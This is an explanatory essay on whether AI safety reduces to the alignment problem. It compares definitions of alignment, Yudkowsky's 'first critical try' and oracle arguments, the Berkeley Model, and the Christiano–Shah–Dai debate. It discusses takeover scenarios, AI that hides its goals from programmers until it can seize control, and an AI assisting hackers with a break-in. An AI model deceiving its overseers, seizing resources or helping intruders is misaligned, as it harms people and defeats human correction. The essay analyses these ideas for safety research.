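# Is AI safety one problem? Whether other safety problems depend on alignment

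## What it would mean for one safety problem to contain the others

AI safety is the work of preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. These harms include ordinary accidents, such as a crash by a self-driving car; misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI to cause harm; and takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans to pursue their own goals. Much of the writing on AI safety focuses on "alignment", which in its loosest sense means that an AI's behaviour or goals match what some person or group wants. Some writers think most other safety problems depend on alignment, so that solving it would make problems such as misuse and unreliable behaviour disappear or become routine work. Other writers deny that most safety problems depend on any single one. The two sides disagree partly about AI and partly about what "alignment" means.

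*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a small hacking group that can break into familiar systems but then meets a target built on software it doesn't know. The group might give up without help, but it turns to an AI, which explains the architecture, interprets the logs and adapts the group's existing code. Each answer is permissible on its own, but together they make the break-in feasible. The AI has faithfully done what its users asked, which raises the question of whether this was a failure of alignment.

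Großmann calls the AI aligned and concludes from the harm that alignment is not enough. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) counts malicious use among the possible sources of alignment failure. Even if everyone agrees about what the AI did, whether it counts as an alignment failure depends on how alignment is defined.

### Four meanings of alignment

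The widest definition comes from *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a page on the explanatory website Arbital, last updated in January 2017. It defines alignment as the research topic of how to build sufficiently advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), meant "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for ideas still under debate. He thought "safety" too weak a word because engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety"; making a bridge stay up is part of building it. By this definition, the hackers' AI is an alignment failure if it is advanced enough to qualify, because running it produced a bad outcome.

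In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a much narrower definition, now usually called intent alignment. An AI is aligned with its operator, he wrote, when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose an AI goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the AI as aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wants and was only wrong about what that is. Under this definition, knowledge and ability are part of competence, so more knowledge would make the AI a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

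The hackers' AI passes this test if the hackers are its operators. If the operator is the company that built it, and the company forbids help with break-ins, the answer depends on whether the AI understood the purpose behind the questions. If it didn't, it made a mistake, as with the apples. If it understood and answered anyway, it was not trying to do what the company wants.

Value alignment goes beyond carrying out instructions. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. So the hackers' AI may be perfectly aligned with the hackers' values and hardly at all with humanity's. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the phrase "value alignment problem" and treats the problem as the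 main subproblem of alignment in the broad sense. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found high-level agreement on what value alignment means, but definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. David Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), gives a practical reason to distinguish value alignment from intent alignment. A translation app only needs to translate when asked, but an agent that acts unprompted and holds "the keys to the kingdom" may do things its owner dislikes, and the owner may never regain control.

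Jha and colleagues call a fourth meaning of alignment "task reliability". An AI is aligned in this sense if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible. An AI that buys apples for someone who wants oranges now fails, although it was aligned in Christiano's sense, and the hackers' AI succeeds. An observer often can't tell why a model failed. As BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?* points out, a wrong answer may mean that the model can't do the task, or that it can but is trying to do something else.

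The meaning of "alignment" has shifted from preventing AI takeover towards making AI perform tasks reliably. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to work of around 2016 on very advanced future systems, and academics and industry researchers adopted it over the next few years. GPT-3, the later forerunner of ChatGPT, could translate "apple" into French if a user first gave it a list of translated fruit, but it did not follow instructions. According to Krueger, alignment techniques turned it into a product that did not need such prompts, and researchers began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what we want. By 2025 the working definition in much safety research was "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which says the definition refers to behaviour rather than goals because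 scientists do not know what goals, if any, current systems have. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) objects that a term for making superhuman minds turn out well now covers a much easier job.

Christiano objects that the broad sense of "alignment" includes too much, since almost everyone who works on AI believes their work helps AI produce good outcomes. Yudkowsky's wording counts AI ethics as alignment, and also work that makes AI more capable, if greater capability improves the results. It would even include a piece of fundamental physics, if knowing it kept an AI from accidentally running a catastrophic experiment. "Every safety problem is an alignment problem" is then true by definition, so it can't be used to work out whether solving one problem would help with another.

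Großmann adds that the harm an AI contributes to may be impossible to foresee when it acts. Suppose an AI in the year 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and transformers later contributed to severe harm. If alignment is judged by outcomes, the AI was misaligned all along, though nobody in 2000 could have known it. Großmann proposes setting the target beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time.

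We can also describe the hackers' case without settling what "alignment" means. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses a distinction from safety engineering, where meeting the intent behind a system is a requirement like any other, while safety concerns harm to others, including harm that arises from the intent itself. In these terms, the hackers' AI met its requirement but was unsafe. That seems right, and it leaves open whether solving some alignment problem would have prevented the harm.

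### Six problems under one name

Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, an essay for the AI Objectives Institute inspired by internal writings of Tushita Jha, lists six problems that at least some people concerned with AI risk call "the alignment problem":

- P1, takeover avoidance: preventing a takeover by AI agents that have come to pursue goals of their own.
- P2, intelligibility: making an AI's information processing or reasoning understandable to people.
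- P3, task reliability: making AIs good at solving problems as the user or designer specified them.
- P4, human agency: making sure that AI systems enhance people's agency and don't erode it.
- P5, value learning: getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function, that is, a measure of how much people value each possible outcome.
- P6, long-term outcomes: making sure that AI systems lead to desirable results for society as a whole and over the long run.

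Grietzer argues that treating any one of these problems as central assumes a theory of how the other five relate to it. Anyone who holds such a theory can be asked to explain that relation for each of the five.

Misuse does not have its own line. The hackers' case is closest to P6, because their AI satisfied P3. Robustness, which in *The Singapore Consensus* means continuing to behave as intended on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, fits best with P3. Assurance (being able to tell, with good grounds, whether an AI is aligned or safe) draws on P2 but is not the same, and Krueger suspects that it is harder than alignment.

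A commenter on Grietzer's essay defends the broad word anyway, comparing it to "ethics", which covers everything from organ allocation to whether moral statements can be true but is still narrower than "philosophy". That is a fair defence of a label for a field, but a premise in an argument about which problems depend on which has to be more precise.

### Five ways to be subordinate

The claim that a safety problem "comes under" alignment can mean several things, and they don't stand or fall together.

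A problem may be part of a larger one by definition, even if solving the rest of the larger problem would not solve it. For example, Yudkowsky counts the debate over how fast an AI might gain capability as part of alignment theory, but a method for pointing an AI in a chosen direction would not tell anyone how fast it will improve.

Subordination by solution means that solving one problem also solves the other. This can be true even when neither problem is part of the other. Christiano's example is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. He thinks an AI is likely to prove it, but he doesn't think that makes it an alignment problem.

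Two problems may also share a cause, but that doesn't guarantee that one solution will fix both. Peter Eckersley, the late founder of the AI Objectives Institute, regarded the danger from powerful AI optimisers as an extension of the damage that market failures and misaligned corporations already do. If he was right, AI takeover and AI-driven profiteering could both come from relentless pursuit of a target that leaves out the public good. But a technique that kept AI agents from seizing power would still leave a company free to use an obedient AI to pursue profit.

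A problem may also have lower priority than another, because it matters less or can wait. Christiano left an AI's moral and psychological errors out of his definition of intent alignment partly because he judged them much less urgent, a ranking the researcher Wei Dai disputes, and partly because he expected them to need "totally different techniques". In his view, then, solving intent alignment would not remove these lower-priority errors.

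Last, a problem may be subordinate by method. People call it "merely empirical", meaning that it needs experiment, iteration and ordinary product improvement, while the master problem needs deep thought. This is compatible with its being the most pressing problem of all. Suppose that users can "jailbreak" a chatbot, which means getting forbidden instructions out of it with adversarial prompts, and suppose that testing and patching would stop them. The company should still do the patching before it releases the model. (The second supposition is generous. Großmann cites a proof that for some language models no efficient filter on the inputs can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.)

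### Two tests

A safety problem is a master problem only if solving it would also solve the others. Showing that two problems have a common cause, or that one is more urgent, doesn't establish this. A pair of thought experiments is a better test.

For the sufficiency test, suppose that someone has solved the proposed master problem, then list what remains unsolved. For the necessity test, ask whether anyone could solve a given safety problem while the master problem stays open. Write M for the proposed master problem, P for another safety problem, S(X) for "someone has solved X", and R for routine further work:

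M is sufficient for P if S(M) and R ⇒ S(P); M is necessary for P if S(P) ⇒ S(M).

The arrow means that the right side holds in every realistic case where the left side does. A problem that passes the sufficiency test is a derivative problem. Whoever runs the test should define R beforehand, because if "routine work" can include new laws, better policing and institutional reform, nearly any problem will count as derivative of nearly any other.

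The hackers' case shows how much the choice of M matters. If M is intent alignment and the hackers are the operators, M holds because the AI is trying to do what they want, but the harm to everyone else remains. Cotra (2023) makes the same distinction in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, where perfect alignment means only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent, which doesn't ensure that AI is good for the world. If M is instead alignment in the broad sense, the test is passed trivially, because P6 is close to being M under another name.

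Solving one problem can be sufficient for solving another without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Grietzer describes a view that includes one claim of each kind, which he calls the Berkeley Model after work at a University of California research group in the late 2010s. On this view, value learning is effectively necessary for avoiding takeover, so S(P1) ⇒ S(P5), and effectively sufficient for a good future, so S(P5) ⇒ S(P6). Grietzer disputes both claims. A halt to AI development is an obvious candidate for a counterexample to the necessity claim, since it would avoid takeover without anyone teaching an AI human values. Another is locking the AI in a very secure box, which Christiano explicitly places outside alignment.

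Whether these counterexamples are fair depends on what counts as solving a problem. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, a set of notes by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, includes in a solution the ability to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligent AI agents. A halt gives up those benefits. If solving P1 has the same condition, a halt avoids takeover without solving P1, so it is not a counterexample to the necessity claim.

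In this notation, S(X) is either true or false, but real solutions are partial. Krueger points out that no AI has ever been perfectly aligned, and that nobody knows how aligned is aligned enough. Even if a complete solution to M would solve P, the partial solution that engineers actually reach might do little to solve P.

### Two readings of "merely empirical"

On one reading, a merely empirical problem needs no new concepts, because researchers already know what a solution would look like and only need experiments to find it. People disagree about whether alignment is merely empirical in this sense. A commenter quoted in *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* complains that safety-minded AI companies treat alignment as purely a machine-learning problem, and puts the chance that they are wrong at 70%. *AI risk intro 2* describes a view on which people are so confused about intelligence,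 values and optimisers that conceptual work has to come first. If the companies are right, alignment is itself merely empirical, and the label does not distinguish it from the problems said to depend on it.

On the other reading, somebody will fix the problem anyway while developing products. This is a claim about incentives, and it can be false even when the problem is conceptually easy. Jha and colleagues mention recommender systems, which maximise clicks as their designers intend and which some researchers blame for addiction or polarisation. Ordinary experiments might be enough to reduce polarisation, but a firm that earns money from clicks has little reason to run them.

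A commercial motive also doesn't guarantee that a safety problem gets fixed. Chatbot makers have good reason to want fewer hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. Yet Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in 2025, had higher hallucination rates on one of the company's own tests than its earlier GPT-4.5. Two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and later models may well have done better, but these two show that "ordinary product improvement" can make one safety problem worse while the product becomes more capable overall.

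## The view that alignment is the master problem

The case for treating alignment as the master problem is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Its proponents include Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI and, for part of the argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ordinary product improvement might one day stop chatbots from hallucinating, but they don't expect it to make a superintelligence safe.

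The case for this view has four premises. Nobody can build a superintelligence that is both safe and useful without solving alignment. If somebody builds a superintelligence without solving it, the superintelligence kills everyone, and the other safety problems no longer matter. If somebody solves alignment, humanity gains a superintelligence that can help with the remaining problems. And people can't find the solution by trial and error, because they couldn't recover from the first serious failure.

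In terms of the two tests, the premise about safe and useful superintelligence implies that alignment is necessary, and the premise about the helper implies that it is sufficient, or close to it. The other two premises are reasons to work on alignment first.

### Why the first failure would be final

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) explains that an unaligned superintelligence would be dangerous even if nobody gave it a malicious goal. If its only goal were to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, it would have a reason to take the resources that people live on and use them for more computers. People would object, so it would also have a reason to get them out of the way. Nearly any other goal would give it the same reasons, a pattern that writers on AI risk call "instrumental convergence". Greater intelligence wouldn't correct the goal, because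 an intelligent system can pursue any goal.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom think the change could be sudden. If computers become very cheap before anyone works out the software for general intelligence, people could run enormous numbers of copies of that software as soon as it exists. And an AI as good as its designers at designing AI could improve itself, then use its improved abilities to make further improvements.

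In "AGI Ruin", an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky sets a low bar for solving alignment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.) He would accept a powerful AGI that completes one world-changing engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. He doesn't require a proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. He also thinks anyone who could get the chance of killing everybody clearly below 100% could get it below 5% with only slightly more effort.

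Yudkowsky calls the first use of an AI that could kill everyone the "first critical try". One of his examples is an AI that can design molecular machines, get onto the internet and pay someone to assemble them. Engineers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't correct the dangerous system after it fails, because the failure would kill them. They have to train it while its abilities are still harmless and rely on the result carrying over when those abilities become dangerous.

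Some problems may not appear until an AI is capable enough to have them. An AI won't try to deceive its programmers about its goals before it is able to, and it may show no willingness to seize control until it has a realistic chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky suggests that if deception is about average in how early it appears, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear after it. Researchers could provoke such problems early in the laboratory, but he thinks this helps only if they foresee all the problems, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work later. Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment* adds that even an easy problem can take a project by surprise if a fix works on its early form but fails on a later form that nobody foresaw.

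Yudkowsky also thinks there is a deadline for solving alignment, because he expects five more developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. He says people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that Bostrom also thinks people would have to put one of two kinds of control in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could have a decisive advantage over them. The first kind limits what the AI can do, and the second shapes what it wants. Only the second is alignment in the narrower senses.

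The strength of the "first critical try" argument depends on how well safety methods carry over from weaker systems. If methods that work on each generation of AI keep working on the next, the first dangerous system may not be very different from the ones before it. Experiments can partly settle whether they do. But even if Yudkowsky is right, the finality of an alignment failure doesn't make other safety problems depend on alignment. An engineered pandemic could also be final. If everyone would die without alignment, that is an excellent reason to work on it first, but it doesn't follow that solving it would solve any other problem.

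### "Friendly AI-complete"

Yudkowsky used to call an aligned superintelligence "Friendly AI". LessWrong, the discussion forum he founded, defines a problem as "Friendly AI-complete" if solving it is equivalent to creating Friendly AI.

The word "complete" comes from computer science. NP, the class in the conjecture P ≠ NP, contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as drawing up a school timetable without clashes. Write A ≤ B when a method for solving B, plus a quick translation, gives a method for solving A. Then:

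C is NP-complete if C is in NP and A ≤ C for every A in NP.

A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Fanya Montalvo borrowed the idea when she coined "AI-complete" for problems so hard that a machine able to solve one could presumably solve all the main problems of AI. If F is the problem of creating Friendly AI, and "quick translation" now means routine further work, the corresponding definition is:

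X is Friendly AI-complete if F ≤ X and X ≤ F.

According to LessWrong, MIRI argues that every design for a safe superintelligence belongs to this class. The examples are an "oracle", which only answers questions; a "tool", which Alignment Forum likens to a calculator; and a "nanny", a moderately superintelligent AI that stops anyone from building a more advanced one until people know how to do so safely.

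The most detailed argument is about oracles, and comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) post *Dreams of Friendliness*. It responds to the suggestion that a superintelligence built only to answer questions would have no goals, so nobody would need to make it friendly. Yudkowsky replies that good answers are very rare among all the things a computer could print. To find them, the AI has to decide what to learn and how to reason, and it may have to rewrite its own code to become superintelligent. People overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, although it draws on a watch, a brain and years of practice.

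A process that searches hard for good answers may find dangerous ways to improve them. In an extreme case described in LessWrong's entry on oracle AI, the oracle could answer more accurately by turning all the matter around it, including people, into computer hardware.

So the proposer adds a rule that the AI must have no effect on the world except through its answers. No physical machine can obey it. A spinning hard drive moves nearby objects by tiny distances, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. If the AI counts any breach as infinitely bad, and every available action is a breach, the rule gives it no basis for choosing among actions. The designers therefore need a rule that forbids only the effects that matter and allows answers to questions "the way the programmers meant them". Yudkowsky says writing such a rule is itself "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem".

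Even if the designers succeed, the oracle's answers will still change the world, because people act on them. An oracle that doesn't share its users' values has no reason to warn them that a plan will destroy something they care about. Finally, Yudkowsky imagines asking the oracle, "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" Anyone whose oracle can answer this correctly can then build Friendly AI.

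Only that last step has the form of a reduction, the kind of proof that computer scientists use to establish completeness. It shows that F ≤ X, because one could ask the oracle to solve the problem of Friendly AI and read the code from its answer. But this works only if the oracle can answer that question. An oracle for protein structures couldn't, and even a superintelligent oracle might be far better at physics than at ethics. So the reduction doesn't cover every safe superintelligence.

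It also leaves open which problem must be solved first. If F ≤ X, whoever has the oracle can use it to create Friendly AI, but they may have built the oracle without understanding Friendly AI. S(X) ⇒ S(F) would then be true, but the oracle would help produce alignment, whereas MIRI's argument requires that alignment be needed to build the oracle. The difficulty with this route is knowing whether to trust the program the oracle produces. A computer can quickly check a solution to an NP problem, but nobody knows a quick way to check that a program always does the right thing.

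The other steps are arguments about difficulty. They make it plausible that anyone building a safe oracle will run into some of the same problems as someone building Friendly AI, but they don't show that the two tasks are equivalent. Yudkowsky writes that he isn't denying that people could build an oracle. LessWrong cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's claim that building a nanny AI *could* require solving all the problems of Friendly AI. A proof of completeness would need exact definitions of both problems and a limit on how much work the translation takes, and these arguments have neither. They do support the practical advice in *Dreams of Friendliness* to check whether a proposal that seems to avoid the hard part of Friendly AI has moved it to step two.

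### Safety without aligned goals

The claim that alignment is necessary fails if an AI could be as useful as a superintelligence and still be safe without the right goals. The simplest candidates are narrow tools such as chess engines, which won't take over the world whatever their goals. Yudkowsky agrees, but he objects in the essay on MIRI's site that a sponge is also very safe and doesn't stop a less careful developer from destroying the world six months later. By "useful" he means capable of a "pivotal" act, one large enough to keep everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is burning all the GPUs, the chips that run AI. He thinks no AI is both strong enough to do something like that and weak enough to be harmless without aligned goals.

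This makes the premise easier to defend, but also much narrower. The premise is now that people need alignment to build an AI that can stop every other developer, and whether they need such an AI depends on what the other developers do. In the discussion below *Dreams of Friendliness*, one commenter predicts that anyone who relies on an oracle, with slow humans carrying out its advice, will soon face a robot army from someone with a different strategy. Another replies that if developers can cooperate on making AI friendly, they can also agree to build only oracles. Muehlhauser and Bostrom doubt that such restraint would last, because governments will want to be first, so they think confining AI may only delay the danger. They may well be right, but then alignment is necessary because governments fail to restrain developers, and it would be less necessary if governments succeeded.

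Yudkowsky writes in his essay that restraint by the most powerful developers only postpones the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stops completely worldwide. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. So two of the best-known defenders of this view now recommend a way of avoiding takeover that leaves alignment unsolved, at least for now.

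Some researchers hope to get superhuman abilities from a system that isn't an agent, meaning that it doesn't make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, with explicit estimates of its uncertainty, but would not act in the world. Carlsmith's essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, based on his notes of the same title, mentions several other routes to the benefits of superintelligence, including fast AI agents only somewhat better than humans, agents that care only about the short term, and enhanced human brains. He warns that such routes may be slower or more expensive.

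Defenders of the master-problem view reply that such systems are either weak or agents in disguise. The second claim appears in LessWrong's entry on oracle AI, with the argument that few possible beliefs are correct, so whatever selects the correct ones is an optimiser with the goal of having correct beliefs, and more computing power would serve that goal. But selecting correct results doesn't have to involve seeking computing power. A program that proves theorems also picks out a few correct results from a vast number of possibilities, but it doesn't try to get more computers, because that isn't one of the options it searches through. An AI trained to answer very hard questions might start to consider such options, but that depends on how people build and train it, and we can't infer it from the definition of "optimiser".

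In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) argue that alignment with human values has no well-defined target, because people disagree about morality, and that an improving AI will get better at escaping any constraint people impose on it. They would instead rely on the AI's rationality, which should increase as it improves. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that any rational agent with purposes contradicts itself if it denies the Principle of Generic Consistency, which tells agents to respect other people's freedom and well-being as well as their own. In 2019, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller translated his argument into formal logic and checked it with theorem-proving software.

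Kornai and colleagues would start with AIs in a sandbox, where they could act only by using a theorem prover and output only verified proofs. Developers would set them four series of problems, running from understanding formulas, through word problems and classical mathematics, to moral reasoning. The sandbox is a fair example of safety without aligned goals, since a proof checker can accept or reject a proof whatever the AI that wrote it was trying to achieve. But it supplies only proofs, and Yudkowsky would point out that it doesn't stop anyone else from building an AI without one.

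*Safety without alignment* ultimately aims for an AI that finds Gewirth's principle so compelling that it can't depart from it. Such an AI would be aligned on any broad definition, so this part of the paper proposes a way to achieve alignment. The proposal also depends on the doubtful assumption that proving the principle would motivate an AI to follow it. The software confirmed that Gewirth's conclusion follows from his premises, but an AI could confirm the same thing and still pursue something else. If Muehlhauser and Bostrom are right that intelligence and motivation vary independently, better reasoning alone won't prevent that.

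### The Berkeley Model

A second form of the view, the Berkeley Model, makes value learning the master problem. It holds that value learning is necessary for avoiding takeover and sufficient for a good future. According to Grietzer, these claims assume that every advanced AI is either an agent with a human utility function or an agent that wants to take over or eliminate humanity. On this model, the main open question about today's AI research is whether making AI more reliable at its tasks is also progress towards giving it human values. Grietzer disputes three of the model's assumptions, and says that fewer technical researchers now hold them but that they still influence discussions of strategy.

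"Content indifference" is the assumption that engineers can find a way to give an AI values without knowing which values people will choose. Grietzer objects that a value may be easy to convey by one training method and hard by another. For instance, a method that needs a numerical score would suit a company that wanted clicks, which are easy to count, unlike dignity. Early AI products may also change what people believe and want before anyone chooses the values.

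A defender could answer that the AI should learn a procedure instead of a fixed list of values. Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe a proposal to give machines an algorithm for working out what we would value if we knew more and were wiser. They want to leave room for moral progress, because if the ancient Greeks had programmed their own values into such machines, slavery might have lasted forever. Engineers would then need to know much less about the final values. But someone would still have to decide whose values the procedure starts from and what counts as wiser, and those choices could suit some training methods better than others.

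The "value-learning bottleneck" is the assumption that the main challenge in AI safety is to teach AI a human utility function. Grietzer points out that people treat their friends with care without knowing everything their friends want. Knowing human values also isn't enough, since an AI could understand them and not care about them. Besides, an AI product may have no single set of values to get right. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its language model, later training with human feedback, hidden instructions, plug-ins, the interface and its users' habits.

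The point about caring is easy to answer. In the Berkeley Model, an AI is aligned if it *has* a human utility function, and an agent that has one acts on it, so an AI that only understands human values doesn't qualify. A defender could also say that in a product with many parts, a sufficiently capable agent would come to dominate the other parts. Grietzer takes that scenario seriously but expects the most influential systems of the near future to be composites.

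Friendship is the harder case for the model. Its defenders can say that friends already share most of their values and have limited power over each other, whereas a superintelligence that pursued some human values to the extreme might sacrifice the rest. This assumes that nobody could restrain or correct the superintelligence. Carlsmith doesn't assume this in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*. He thinks that limits on what an AI can do, and motives that work like moral rules (such as a refusal to lie), can probably help keep it safe, and he wants people to keep the ability to correct it or shut it down. A commenter on Grietzer's essay thinks that AI that follows its creators' instructions is much easier to build than AI with full value alignment, and expects companies to build the former. If a superintelligence that follows instructions can be safe, people can avoid takeover without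 teaching it a complete human utility function, and the necessity claim is false.

"Context independence" is the assumption that the social and economic conditions in which people develop AI make little difference to how it turns out. Eckersley's worry about profit-maximising AI is a reason to doubt this assumption. The AI Objectives Institute has since extended the worry from markets to bureaucracies, political conflicts and ideologies, all of which may influence the design and use of AI.

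The best reply is that these conditions matter only while human institutions are in charge. A superintelligence could repair bad institutions if it had human values, or destroy good ones if it didn't. That may be true after superintelligence arrives, but some company or government first has to build it and decide whose values it will learn, and the pressures Eckersley worried about apply to that decision. Grietzer admits that his picture also makes a technical assumption, which is that AI can serve a company's pursuit of profit only if the company can at least partly control it.

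### How much would a solution solve?

What a superintelligent helper could do depends on what counts as solving alignment. Muehlhauser and Bostrom hope for an AI that would avert catastrophe and also do "enormous good". In "Dreams of Friendliness", a full Friendly AI foresees the consequences of its actions, cares about the ones that people care about and avoids plans they would reject. Such an AI would help with almost any safety problem. "AGI Ruin" sets a lower standard, by which developers have solved alignment if their AI completes one enormous task and leaves survivors. Alignment is more plausibly necessary by the lower standard and more plausibly sufficient by the higher one. The master-problem view needs a single standard on which both claims hold.

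Carlsmith's standard falls in between. In his essay, people have solved the alignment problem when they have met four conditions:

- Safety: they have avoided a "loss of control", in which AIs that have gone rogue become the dominant actors on the planet.
- Benefits: they have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
- Creation: they have built superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation: they can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

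He distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it and from handling it. People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They handle it if they build such agents but use them safely, and only for limited work such as mathematics. In either case, they might still get the benefits by other means. If they give up the benefits for safety, he calls the result a "costly non-failure", which he thinks people should accept if necessary.

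A solution in this sense can be partial and temporary. It doesn't require that the same methods work on still more capable AI, that careful developers can keep up with reckless ones, or that humanity stays safe for the next few decades. A company might solve the problem when another company's rogue AI is already loose, or when the company that solved it has too little power to do anything about its rivals. "Access" to the benefits also doesn't guarantee that anyone enjoys them. A totalitarian regime that could use its superintelligence to cure cancer, but uses it for repression instead, still has access in Carlsmith's sense.

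Carlsmith therefore says that solving alignment is not "enough on its own", especially under strong competition. He most wants a solution to provide safe, superintelligent help with the transition to advanced AI, including the design of the next generation of systems, other urgent risks to humanity's survival, and cooperation between governments and companies. If these AI helpers report that they don't know how to make more capable AI safe, he argues, humans working alone wouldn't have done any better.

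So only a weaker form of the premise about the helper holds, and it fails the sufficiency test. On Carlsmith's definition, solving alignment means only that somebody can get excellent help with another safety problem. Whether they solve it depends on whether they want to, how much time they have and what their rivals are doing.

Bostrom also appears to have seen governance as a separate task. Slides by Bostrom (2017) list "solve scalable control" and "solve AI governance problem" among the things people can do now to make a good outcome more likely. He would have had little reason to list both if he had thought that solving control would also solve governance.

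## The view that the AI's intentions are the urgent part

Someone who treats governance as a separate task, as Bostrom seems to, can still think that one technical problem matters far more than the others. Christiano took a position like this when he defined intent alignment in 2018. He separated an AI's motives from its competence, meaning its knowledge and ability, and argued that the motives are the more urgent problem. He didn't claim that solving it would solve everything else.

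The researcher Rohin Shah defended this split in a comment on Christiano's post. He wrote that an AI that is trying to do what we want could certainly make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction. If so, people have to get the motives right before AI becomes very powerful, but they can fix many of the mistakes later. The argument depends on whether a well-meaning AI's mistakes are less dangerous, and on whether they become rarer as AI improves.

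### Apples and oranges

Christiano gives the example of an AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator prefers them to oranges. Whether this AI "is trying to do what its operator wants" depends on how the phrase is read. On the *de re* reading, it means that the AI is trying to get the particular thing the operator wants, oranges, which is false. On the *de dicto* reading, it means that the AI's aim is to do whatever its operator wants, which is true even though the AI is mistaken about the fruit. Christiano's definition of alignment uses the *de dicto* reading, so this AI counts as aligned.

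An AI's motive affects whether better information will correct its behavior. For example, an AI might buy apples for an operator who wants oranges. If it aims to do whatever the operator wants, it will switch to oranges once it learns this, and nobody has to change its aim. If it wanted apples for reasons of its own, it would keep buying them and might hide it.

An aligned AI would also try to ask questions when its operator would want it to. Before it leaves for the shop, it should weigh how much the fruit matters, how sure it is of what the operator wants and how annoying a question would be. It can get this wrong too, for example by misunderstanding when it's all right to interrupt.

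An aligned AI can still make mistakes much worse than buying the wrong fruit. It may not foresee a bad side effect, or it may build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Shah says a well-meaning AI could still cause extinction through the second mistake, so he claims only that good intentions make extinction less likely.

Shah compares Christiano's split with an older plan, in which researchers define the behaviour they want and then find a way to produce it. He thinks a slightly wrong definition could be disastrous under the older plan, because a powerful optimiser would exploit the gap between what people wrote down and what they meant. Under Christiano's split, he expects incompetence to cause mostly small problems. He hopes that slightly worse motives won't make a huge difference either, though he admits this depends on what "slightly worse" means. He finds it easy to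 imagine a person who sincerely tries to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals.

Both of them admit that the split is imprecise. Christiano says it's unclear what "trying" means for an AI. We can't infer an AI's motives just from the objective its developers trained it on, because evolution optimised humans for reproduction and people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. The idea also stops applying at very low levels of ability, since an assistant that can't recognise its operator can hardly be loyal or disloyal. These problems make the view hard to test on real models, because experimenters observe behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from a bad motive or a lack of skill.

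### Dai's objection

In a reply to Shah's comment, Wei Dai said the split could be a useful way to divide the problem. But he objected that it moves some urgent problems into "competence" and so implies that they matter less. His examples included helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs.

Dai worries that even an aligned AI could corrupt people's values by accident. Machine-learning systems often go wrong in situations unlike those they trained on, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. An AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might invent entertainments that are harder to resist than video games. It might sincerely try to help with a moral question and produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

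Christiano conceded that it's bad to use a definition to set research priorities implicitly, and said he shouldn't have written that the problems he left out were much less urgent. He kept the definition because these still seemed to him to be different problems, and a separate name lets people compare their importance and try to solve them separately. He also still thought that motives were more urgent, but now he gave a rough calculation instead of a definition. He put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 years of subjective time at more than 1/3, and guessed that misalignment would destroy about 20% of the future's value in those cases:

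1/3 × 20% ÷ 20 years ≈ 0.3% of the future's value per year.

He thought work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective. Dai thought well-meaning AI corrupting human values was about as great a risk as badly motivated AI, and put the probability of each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that time.

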